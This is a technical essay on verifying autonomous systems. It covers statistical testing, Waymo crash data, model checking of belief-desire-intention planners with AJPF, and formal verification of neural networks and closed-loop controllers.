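If the specifications and models are incomplete, one option is to run the system for a long time and count the accidents. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than 1 accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. The calculation works as it did for the person detector, with hours in place of encounters. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), and setting that to 5% gives:

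*T* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For 1 accident per million hours, that comes to about 3 million hours without an accident. Running without pause, one robot would need 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days.

A single accident raises the required total to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days for the same fleet. The robots also have to be much safer than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If their true rate were exactly 1 accident per million hours, they would have a 5% chance of completing the 3 million hours without one. To have a 90% chance, their rate would have to be about 28 times lower.

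Software updates make this worse. If the developer releases a new version every month and each version needs fresh evidence, the 1,000 robots never reach 125 days on any version. Some of the old evidence probably carries over, but it is hard to know how much without understanding what the update changed. Leahy and colleagues also point out that the fleet would have to operate unverified while it gathered the data.

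The usual alternative is to break the requirement into smaller ones for the sensors, the decision-making and the brakes. This helps, but it doesn't remove the need for statistical testing. Suppose the barrel robot meets one person an hour and hits anyone it fails to detect. At the earlier target of 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, it would hit someone about every 14 months. A limit of 1 accident per million hours allows at most 1 miss in a million encounters, even if nothing else goes wrong. That is 100 times stricter, so the test would take 100 times as long, or about 250,000 hours.

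Engineers also have to show that a system that meets all the smaller requirements meets the original one. Leahy and colleagues use the example of a car with the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Whether the car follows this rule depends on which sensor signals count as a pedestrian, what the car decides to do, and how it carries out that decision. Engineers describe these parts in different terms, so even if they can verify each one, connecting the results is difficult.

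Sifakis and Harel still argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess a whole autonomous system, because they see no adequate way to model one rigorously. They are probably right, so testing is necessary even though it is insufficient.

### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same arithmetic to road deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

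Waymo has since come close to that distance. By the end of June 2026 it had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
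| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The top row works out to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval around 3 is still below 9.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reached similar conclusions using its own method. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

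If the requirement is that Waymo's cars be involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets, the driving record is good evidence that Waymo met it. But much of that evidence came after the cars had begun carrying passengers, and it leaves several questions open.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 3 deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo's headline categories also combine deaths with serious injuries. One death would raise the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

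The comparison with human drivers is also imperfect. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways and do not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. They do adjust for where in each city Waymo's cars drive, and they correct the human injury figures for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode with the safety engineer, raises further problems, including software that changes during the study period, the role of remote operators, and risks to other road users when a robotaxi stops or brakes for no reason. Remote operators matter particularly here because they may deserve some of the credit for a record that looks fully autonomous.

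Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so the empty miles could make Waymo's driving look safer than it is. They probably explain only part of the difference in injury rates between Waymo and human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% lower than the human benchmark, and the number of people in the Waymo should make little difference to those.

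The results don't transfer to other companies either. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others did not publish their driverless mileage. Its researchers also had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the federal data, and judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads were serious enough for a police report. IIHS's president said the current system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

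Few robot owners could gather 3 million hours of evidence. Someone with ten barrel robots would need about 34 years to log that many.

### Narrower conditions and simpler machines

A narrow operational design domain reduces most of these problems. Suppose the owner of the barrel store limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second. It can then stop in a quarter of a second, after travelling about 6 centimetres. A person could come half a metre closer in that time, so the robot needs a clearance of about 0.6 metres instead of 3 metres. If the owner also locks people out while the robot runs, it has almost no need to detect them.

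Engineers still have to show that the robot stays within its domain. A door switch can show whether the store is locked, but other conditions are harder to check. Leahy and colleagues note that roads are relatively structured, whereas homes vary in different ways. They also want methods that can distinguish a robot that has left its domain from one whose internal model of that domain is wrong, which existing techniques for spotting unusual inputs were not built to do.

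If the owner restricts the barrel robot's surroundings enough, the robot becomes automated rather than autonomous, like a robot on an assembly line. This makes verification easier, partly because the robot has less autonomy. That is a good trade for many jobs, but it is harder to maintain for a company like Waymo, whose business grows by adding cities.

Even a system with simple software, such as a basic robot vacuum cleaner, can be highly autonomous. Leahy and colleagues cite the work of Valentino Braitenberg, who showed how fairly simple machines can produce seemingly complex behaviour by interacting with their surroundings. A program that is easy to read can therefore still behave in ways that are hard to predict. So the difficulty of verification probably depends less on how rarely a human intervenes than on how many kinds of decision the system makes and how open its surroundings are.

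Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of the issues they discuss also apply to conventional systems, but argue that these issues matter more when a system decides with little or no human oversight. That seems right, because engineers have always worked with incomplete requirements and imperfect models, but they could often rely on a person to compensate for them.

Leahy and colleagues also call AI "somewhat orthogonal" to the problem of verifying autonomous systems. A neural network that sorts X-rays for a doctor uses AI with little autonomy, while a rule-based robot working unsupervised in a crowd has autonomy without machine learning. Even if someone proved that the barrel robot's detector never missed a person, its designers would still have to decide what the robot should do about puddles, failed brakes and blocked exits. But the two problems are only partly separate, because Leahy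 and colleagues count decisions that rely on opaque AI among the unsolved problems.

Leahy and colleagues' research agenda covers much more than machine learning. They call for better ways to write requirements, to connect descriptions of a system at different levels, and to define the conditions in which it should work. They also want techniques for verifying planners and fault-diagnosis software, and ways to explain the evidence to users and regulators as well as engineers. They rank these goals by how soon broadly usable solutions are likely, but give no dates. Researchers have already done a good deal of work on verifying fairly simple decisions in well-understood systems, though Leahy and colleagues say problems remain even there.

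## Proving properties of planners written as explicit rules

The planner is the part of the barrel robot whose decisions engineers have the best chance of checking completely. A camera delivers millions of pixel values, but the planner works with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is ahead. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis points out that high-level decision-making software rarely acts on exact sensor readings. Other software first checks whether a reading has crossed some threshold, which leaves a limited number of distinct situations to handle.

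### Beliefs, goals and plans

Researchers who verify planners often write them as *rational agents*, programs that have explicit reasons for what they do. Most use the belief-desire-intention model. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who viewed people as planning agents, and to Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who expressed the idea in a formal logic.

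Belief, desire and intention have narrow meanings in a program, and none requires it to have a mind. A belief is an entry in the program's list of facts, and it may be false. A desire, or goal, is a condition that the program should bring about. It becomes an intention when the program selects a plan to achieve it.

Gwendolen is a programming language for such agents. A Gwendolen program starts with some beliefs and goals, and a set of plans like this one:

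`+!inspect : {B route_ready, ~B person_ahead} <- drive;`

The plan applies when the robot acquires the goal of inspecting something. The guard, in curly brackets, requires that the robot believes a route is ready and does not believe a person is ahead. If both conditions hold, the robot drives. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes an inspection robot whose Gwendolen agent begins with the goal of inspecting location 1 and uses a guarded plan of this kind.

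### Trying every combination of beliefs

The usual tool for checking Gwendolen programs is AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder. It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that explores every path a Java program can take. Gwendolen runs on top of Java, so AJPF can search the planner's actual code instead of a separate model of it, which researchers call *program model checking*. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out a procedure that would come to four steps for the barrel robot:

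1. Engineers disconnect the planner from the camera, map software and motors, and connect it to a small stand-in program.
2. They go through the software that feeds the planner and list every belief it could add or remove.
3. They write the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, which can express claims about what happens over time.
4. They run the planner inside AJPF. Each time the planner acts, the stand-in sends it a random set of beliefs from the list. AJPF treats the random choice as a fork, follows one branch, then backs up and follows the others.

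If AJPF finds a path that violates the formula, it stops and reports the path. If it explores every reachable state without finding such a path, it has proved the formula for that program and those inputs.

The stand-in lets a person appear, vanish and reappear between one action and the next, rather than trying to imitate a barrel store, so the result does not depend on how people really move. The one simplification is that beliefs change only when the planner acts, as if its reasoning took no time.

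### A faulty planner and its repair

Suppose the barrel robot's planner has four rules and always uses the first one that applies:

1. If the battery is low, drive to the charger.
2. If a person is ahead, stop.
3. If a route to the next barrel is ready, drive along it.
4. Otherwise, stop.

The designer put the battery rule first because a robot with a flat battery blocks an aisle until someone fetches it. The requirement is that whenever the robot believes a person is ahead, it eventually stops. In temporal logic, with □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", B for "believes" and A for "does", this becomes:

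□(B person_ahead → ◇ A stop)

The stand-in can send three beliefs, so there are eight combinations:

| Battery low | Person ahead | Route ready | Rule used | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 4 | Stop |
| No | No | Yes | 3 | Drive to barrel |
| No | Yes | Either | 2 | Stop |
| Yes | No | Either | 1 | Drive to charger |
| Yes | Yes | Either | 1 | Drive to charger |

The problem is in the last row. AJPF disproves a requirement that something *eventually* happens by finding an infinite path on which it never does. Here it would find one quickly. The battery is low and a person is ahead, so rule 1 applies and the robot drives. The stand-in then sends the same beliefs again, returning the planner to the same state, and the planner can repeat this loop forever without stopping. Someone who tested the robot each morning on a full battery might never see the fault.

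Swapping rules 1 and 2 fixes the error. The planner then stops for every combination that includes a person, and a second run of AJPF would find no violation. Dennis makes the same point with an even simpler planner, which has one rule for obstacles and one for following a path. She says that wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors this method finds.

The requirement itself is still too weak. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that ran into someone and then stopped at the charger would satisfy it. A better one is that the robot never drives while it believes a person is ahead:

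□(A drive → ¬B person_ahead)

The original rules violate this property at the first step where the battery is low and a person is ahead. The repaired rules satisfy it, which proves that the robot never chooses to enter a space it believes is occupied.

The repair also removes the old rules' guarantee that a robot with a low battery would set off for the charger, because someone could stand in front of it forever. Engineers can restore that guarantee by assuming that people eventually move and that the battery reading stays low until the robot has charged. Dennis and colleagues write such assumptions into the theorem. They proved that a search robot would eventually find a trapped person, provided that its sensors are accurate, its motors work and the person stays still. The proof failed when they dropped the last assumption.

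### What the proof covers

The proof does not establish whether the robot's beliefs are true. A robot with its camera unplugged would never believe that a person was ahead, so it would satisfy both requirements. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. Evidence about the detector has to come from other methods.

A check that refers to beliefs can be stronger than one that looks only at actions. Suppose the designer had forgotten the rule about people. The map software usually withdraws a route when someone is standing in it, so in most tests the robot would stop anyway, under the "otherwise" rule. It would appear to stop for people, but it would actually be stopping because it had no route. It would hit someone the first time the map software was slow to withdraw one.

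AJPF would test "person ahead" together with "route ready" and find the fault. If a planner passes for every combination of beliefs, its good behaviour can't depend on two beliefs usually occurring together. The check also separates two kinds of failure that look identical from outside. A robot that hits someone needs new rules if it believed the person was there, or a better detector if it never registered them.

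A guarantee that the robot won't *knowingly* hit anyone is much less than its owner wants, but it does rule out one class of failure entirely. Examiners ask something similar of human pilots, who have to make the right decision with the information available. Fisher and colleagues describe checks of this kind on an aircraft's decision-maker as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in the whole system, and that seems right to me for the barrel robot too.

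### Pilotless aircraft and the rules of the air

The best-documented studies concern pilotless aircraft. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, picked three of the UK's Rules of the Air:

- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
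- No aircraft may taxi without permission.

They chose the first two partly because the rules can conflict. The team wrote a simple version of the decision-maker for SPIN, a standard model checker, and a fuller one in Gwendolen with 44 plans. Both versions satisfied all three rules. They then planted an error in the Gwendolen version so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation. AJPF detected the error, which would make the aircraft start turning right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to get back on course.

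The team also let the aircraft break a rule for the sake of safety. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would turn left as well. Once the agent could do this, the original "turn right" property no longer described what it should do, so the team replaced it with separate properties for each intention of the other aircraft. The agent satisfied all of them, which shows that the exception works as designed. Deciding whether the exception is wise requires validation.

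In a larger 2014 study, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others from interviews with experts about good piloting. Three of the rules about avoiding collisions became the same formula, so the total slightly overstates the range of properties checked. Under that formula, if the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency avoidance phase. They assumed that the sensors are accurate and that separate software then plans and flies a safe route.

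The most useful result was the discovery of a fault that nobody had planted. The agent received its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the old figure at only two of them, so it could hold two fuel levels at once and approve a route based on the wrong one. AJPF found the violation after 28 states, in under six minutes. The team added one deletion to one plan and proved the property for the corrected program. The fault had not shown up in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel.

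Dennis and colleagues had a similar experience with satellites that fly in formation. Their software had already been through tests on physical models and in simulation, where a "gremlin" program broke hardware at chosen moments. Model checking still exposed cases that the plans didn't cover, such as a thruster that reported a second failure after the satellite had repaired it.

### A household robot and ethical choices

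Researchers took a different route with the Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant in a laboratory fitted out as a house. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes how they translated the robot's high-level rules into Brahms, a language for modelling people and agents at work, and then translated the result into the input language of SPIN, a fast, mature model checker. The proof is about the translated rules, so if either translation changes a rule's meaning, the robot may do something that the model never does.

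Researchers have also applied program model checking to ethical decisions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) builds on a "consequence engine", software that predicts the outcomes of a robot's possible actions so that the robot can reject the worst ones. The part that compares outcomes is simple enough to write as an agent and check with AJPF. A 2016 paper by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster, cited by Farrell and colleagues, covers ethical choices more generally. Its agent ranks the principles that each available plan would violate, and the proof shows that the agent picks the least bad plan according to that ranking and its own beliefs.

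For the barrel robot blocking an exit during a fire alarm, such a proof could show that the robot always prefers entering a closed aisle to trapping someone, but not that it has correctly predicted who will be trapped.

### How quickly the search grows

With *n* yes-or-no beliefs, the stand-in program has 2^*n* possible messages to send at every step, so the doubling that troubles model checkers in general applies here too. AJPF is also slow, because it executes real code at each state:

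| System | What the check allowed for | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | No faults | 33 | 10 seconds |
| Satellite | Faults in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Satellite | Faults in three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Cruise control | Any combination of four inputs | 4,906 | 32 minutes |
| Cruise control | Only combinations that fit two assumptions about the driver | 1,677 | 8 minutes |
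| Pilotless aircraft | The fuel property, after the repair | 365 | 1 hour 59 minutes |

The satellite rows are for somewhat different properties, so they give only a rough idea of the growth. The property for three thrusters is weaker, since it allows the satellite to end up either in position or believing that a thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite would reach its position despite repairable faults. They proved this for one thruster, but with three the problem became too large to set up in a reasonable time.

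The satellite checks covered between 3 and 7 states a second, and the aircraft check took nearly 20 seconds per state. In the 2011 aircraft study, SPIN needed milliseconds for its simpler model, while AJPF needed minutes or hours. Computers have become faster since then, but not enough to solve this problem. If each extra belief doubles the work, a machine 100 times faster can handle only six or seven more beliefs.

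Verification can be made faster by excluding combinations of inputs that shouldn't occur. The cruise control program in Dennis's paper receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. Dennis assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and accelerate only when it is safe, which left 10 of the 16 combinations and cut verification time by about three quarters. The proof no longer covers a driver who accelerates when it is unsafe, so a monitor has to check the assumptions while the car is in use.

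Another option is to keep the agent small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Luke Muehlhauser that rules stay fairly readable as they multiply but proof methods do not scale as well. His approach leaves route planning to separate modules, and the agent chooses among the routes they offer. This makes the agent easier to verify but moves some of the difficulty into software that the proof doesn't cover.

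### Rules that somebody has to write

The method also depends on people writing down the right rules and requirements. The UK's Rules of the Air contain about 15,000 words, many of them ambiguous, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) concludes that formalising all the rules would be impractical. Some rules rely on concepts like likelihood or another pilot's intentions, which are hard to express in logic.

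Even the choice of inputs involves judgement. Dennis and colleagues selected the incoming beliefs by hand and suggested automating the step so that nobody overlooks one. AJPF's search is exhaustive only over the beliefs that somebody listed, so if the barrel robot's designers never thought of a belief such as "floor wet", AJPF would not try it.

Machine learning could spare engineers some of this work, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* surveys attempts to combine it with BDI agents. But if a trained network chooses between the robot's plans, the rules no longer determine what the robot does, and AJPF could prove only properties that would hold for every choice the network might make.

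### From the model to the machine

Webster and colleagues acknowledged in 2011 that a mismatch between model and aircraft could make their proofs useless as evidence. If an aircraft's software is written in another language, such as SPARK Ada, a Gwendolen version is only another model of it and may be inaccurate. Their answer was to run the verified agent itself, which is possible because AJPF checks executable code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also recommends such agents because AJPF checks the program that the robot will run, and does so beforehand, so the checking doesn't slow the robot down.

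This only partly closes the gap. AJPF handles only Java, while robots usually combine components in several languages, so the stand-in program replaces everything around the planner. Nobody has proved that the real components send their messages in the same form. If the barrel robot's detector reported `human_ahead` while the planner was checking for `person_ahead`, the robot would keep driving even though the proof was valid.

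The proofs can also be narrower than they first appear. Dennis and colleagues checked their search robot on a three-by-three grid, and the result doesn't automatically extend to larger grids.

### Distances, deadlines and probabilities

Numerical requirements are harder to verify, because the stand-in normally contains no distances or speeds. For the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, Webster and colleagues built a simple physical model of two aircraft meeting head-on. They checked it at sensor ranges from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in one-metre steps, and the rule held each time.

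A comparison with a detailed flight simulator then showed that the model overestimated how far apart the aircraft stayed. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. Aircraft in the model changed heading instantly, whereas real ones turn gradually. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's. The rule held on both figures, but an error of that size could easily change the result for a requirement with a smaller margin.

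The physical model also covered fewer situations, because the other aircraft always approached head-on, whereas the original stand-in could send any alert at any time. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

The barrel robot also needs to start braking in time, while a person is still 3 metres away, but Dennis says that AJPF's property language cannot express timing. For a convoy of vehicles, her team checked the timing with a second tool, UPPAAL, on simplified versions of the agents. To handle probabilities, *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proposes translating agent programs for PRISM, a model checker that calculates how likely an outcome is. For a detector that is right 98% of the time, this would be better than simply assuming that it works.

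Recent research has added options more than it has removed these limits. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) introduces a logic that covers preferences as well as beliefs and intentions, with an algorithm for model checking it. Engineers could use it to state more kinds of requirement, but a richer logic does not make the search smaller. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) uses simulation, which can handle groups of agents too large to search exhaustively but cannot guarantee that no violation remains. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating the verified formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match what the robot is supposed to do. For example, a site manager who read "the robot eventually stops" might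 notice that the requirement sets no time limit for the barrel robot to stop.

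## Proving properties of trained neural networks, and how the two compare

The proofs about the barrel robot's planner start from its beliefs, and its belief that a person is ahead comes from a neural network. Engineers can also prove properties of that network, but they can't do it by trying every input. The four-rule planner has eight combinations of beliefs, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. Network verifiers therefore analyse whole sets of images at once.

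### Asking about every input in a set

A question for a network verifier has two parts, a set of inputs and a set of outputs that would break the requirement. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the property like this, where Φ is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *S* the set of forbidden outputs:

∀*x* ∈ *X*: Φ(*x*) ∉ *S*

For the person detector, *X* might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a worker by at most one brightness level in each pixel value, and *S* might contain every output in which no person is detected. The verifier looks for either a proof that no image in *X* produces an output in *S*, or a counterexample, which is an image in *X* that does. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

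Most networks alternate between weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A common nonlinear step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how the methods work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The output is the distance between the two inputs, so it can't exceed 1, but a verifier has to prove that from the formulas.

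*Bound propagation* pushes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Its simplest form uses intervals. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time. That is impossible, since h₁ = 1 requires x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ = 1 requires the reverse.

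One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1. This method, called *branch and bound*, calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and calculates a new bound for each part.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1. Verifiers in the CROWN family use lines like these. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the verifier usually still has to split.

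Other tools enclose the possible outputs in geometric shapes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is sound because the shape contains every output the network can produce, so if the whole shape satisfies the property, the network does too. If part of the shape violates the property, the network may or may not be able to produce an output there. The method is therefore not *complete*, meaning that it can't always settle whether the property holds. Exact solvers can be complete. They treat each ReLU as a choice between "positive" and "zero" and search for a combination of choices that violates the property.

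Many tools look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, often by adjusting an input step by step towards a forbidden output. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this falsification and classes it as weaker than verification, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

### How hard the problem can get

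If *k* ReLUs could be either positive or zero for inputs in the set, there can be 2^*k* cases. The small example has two such ReLUs and so four cases, but only two matter because the differences have opposite signs. A network with 300 such ReLUs could have about 2 × 10^90 cases. Good bounds greatly reduce this number by showing that many units never change sign or that a whole group of cases is safe.

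Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) cite in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm settles every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

A set of test problems by Edoardo Manino converts logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into ReLU networks, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when its network has a counterexample. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the best tools solved all 100 of Manino's problems in 2026.

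### What the tools could do in 2026

Those problems are part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The overall figure is a little flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on individual sets vary more:

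| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
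| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but couldn't resolve more than a third of the properties of the tiny transformers. One reason is that some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain more complicated nonlinear steps than ReLUs.

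The percentages also don't measure the share of ordinary images a tool can handle. The transformer set excludes questions that a simple method could settle easily and those for which a counterexample had already been found. Its transformers are also scaled down, and they classify only about 60% of normal test images correctly.

The refutations are also useful. The sentence classifiers are supposed to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, however the question is worded, but they failed 61% of the checks.

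The organisers also recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but the set contains few known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to spot. ACT also had 10 incorrect or unsupported results on other sets. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a computer running the network rounds them. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that separate software can check.

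Building a good verifier has at least become easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with ten categories for one set in the competition. One network classified 84% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its answer was both correct and stable for 66% when each value could change by up to 2 levels. For a network of the same design that Kaulen trained for changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%. A person detector with that accuracy would be useless in the barrel store, even if many of its answers were proven stable.

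Researchers have begun to check language models in a similar way, though still with small models and small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on whether tiny changes to the internal representation of a text could alter the next word predicted by GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, far fewer than current models. The method initially approved some cases it should have rejected. Increasing a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed all the observed errors, but cut the approval rate at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The larger multiplier is sensible, but eliminating the errors in 450 trials does not prove that no others exist.

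### A network that acts many times a second

VNN-COMP questions mostly concern a single pass through a network. A network that steers a robot runs repeatedly, and each output affects the next input. To verify it, engineers have to analyse the *closed loop*, the controller together with the physical system it steers. The usual method, reachability analysis, has four steps:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
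2. Enclose every command that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state that the robot could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat to the end of the chosen period, checking that none of the sets overlaps a forbidden region.

The enclosures tend to widen over time. Suppose a network steers the barrel robot towards the centre of an aisle and halves its offset at every step. If the robot starts within 1 metre of the centre, it is within 0.5 metres after one step. But suppose an analysis stores the offset as a range from −1 to 1 and the correction as a range from −0.5 to 0.5, without recording that the correction depends on the offset. It then has to include the case where an offset of 1 and a correction of 0.5 are in the same direction, so the range grows to ±1.5. After ten steps the robot is within a millimetre of the centre, but the computed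 range extends almost 58 metres on either side.

Modern tools keep track of much of this dependence, so they do far better than the simple analysis. But their enclosures still include some states that the robot can't reach, and each step starts from the previous step's whole enclosure, including those states. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces gives tighter results but requires more calculations.

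ARCH-COMP, another friendly competition, has a category for such systems. In 2026 it had 12 benchmarks, including a car following another car, a drone and a docking spacecraft. The controllers are small. The one for the car has five layers of 20 units, and the one for the spacecraft has two layers of 256. They all receive exact values for quantities such as speed, angle and distance rather than camera images. Most of the requirements cover no more than 10 seconds.

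Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of the 23 properties it was given, refuted 7 and left 2 open. For example, it proved in about 3 seconds that a car would keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front suddenly slowed down.

One of the 14 proofs, for balancing a pole on a moving cart, covers less than 3% of the benchmark's intended starting conditions. CORA succeeded only after the team shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, and 0.4^4 is about 0.026. For the spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable over the 40 seconds, but CORA's enclosure grew too large to prove anything.

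The training method also made a large difference to verification time. In one benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training, and about 2 seconds to verify one that its developers had trained on sets of states rather than single points.

### A car that steers by camera

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) did this for a simulated car travelling at a constant 20 miles per hour, where the network controlled only the steering. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network in clear weather and another in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs.

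The team first had to turn "fog" into a set that a verifier could use. At each of many positions along the road, they captured a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same viewpoint, and then blended them:

blended image = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image)

At each position, the verifier has to consider only one unknown number, the strength *s*, instead of thousands of independent pixels. The team split the range of *s*, from 0 to 1, into 16 parts and used CROWN to bound how far the blend could move the steering in each part.

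They also needed a limit on steering errors. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If a steering error Δδ lasts for *T* seconds at speed *v*, a car with wheelbase *L* drifts sideways by about:

drift = *v*² *T*² Δδ / (2*L*)

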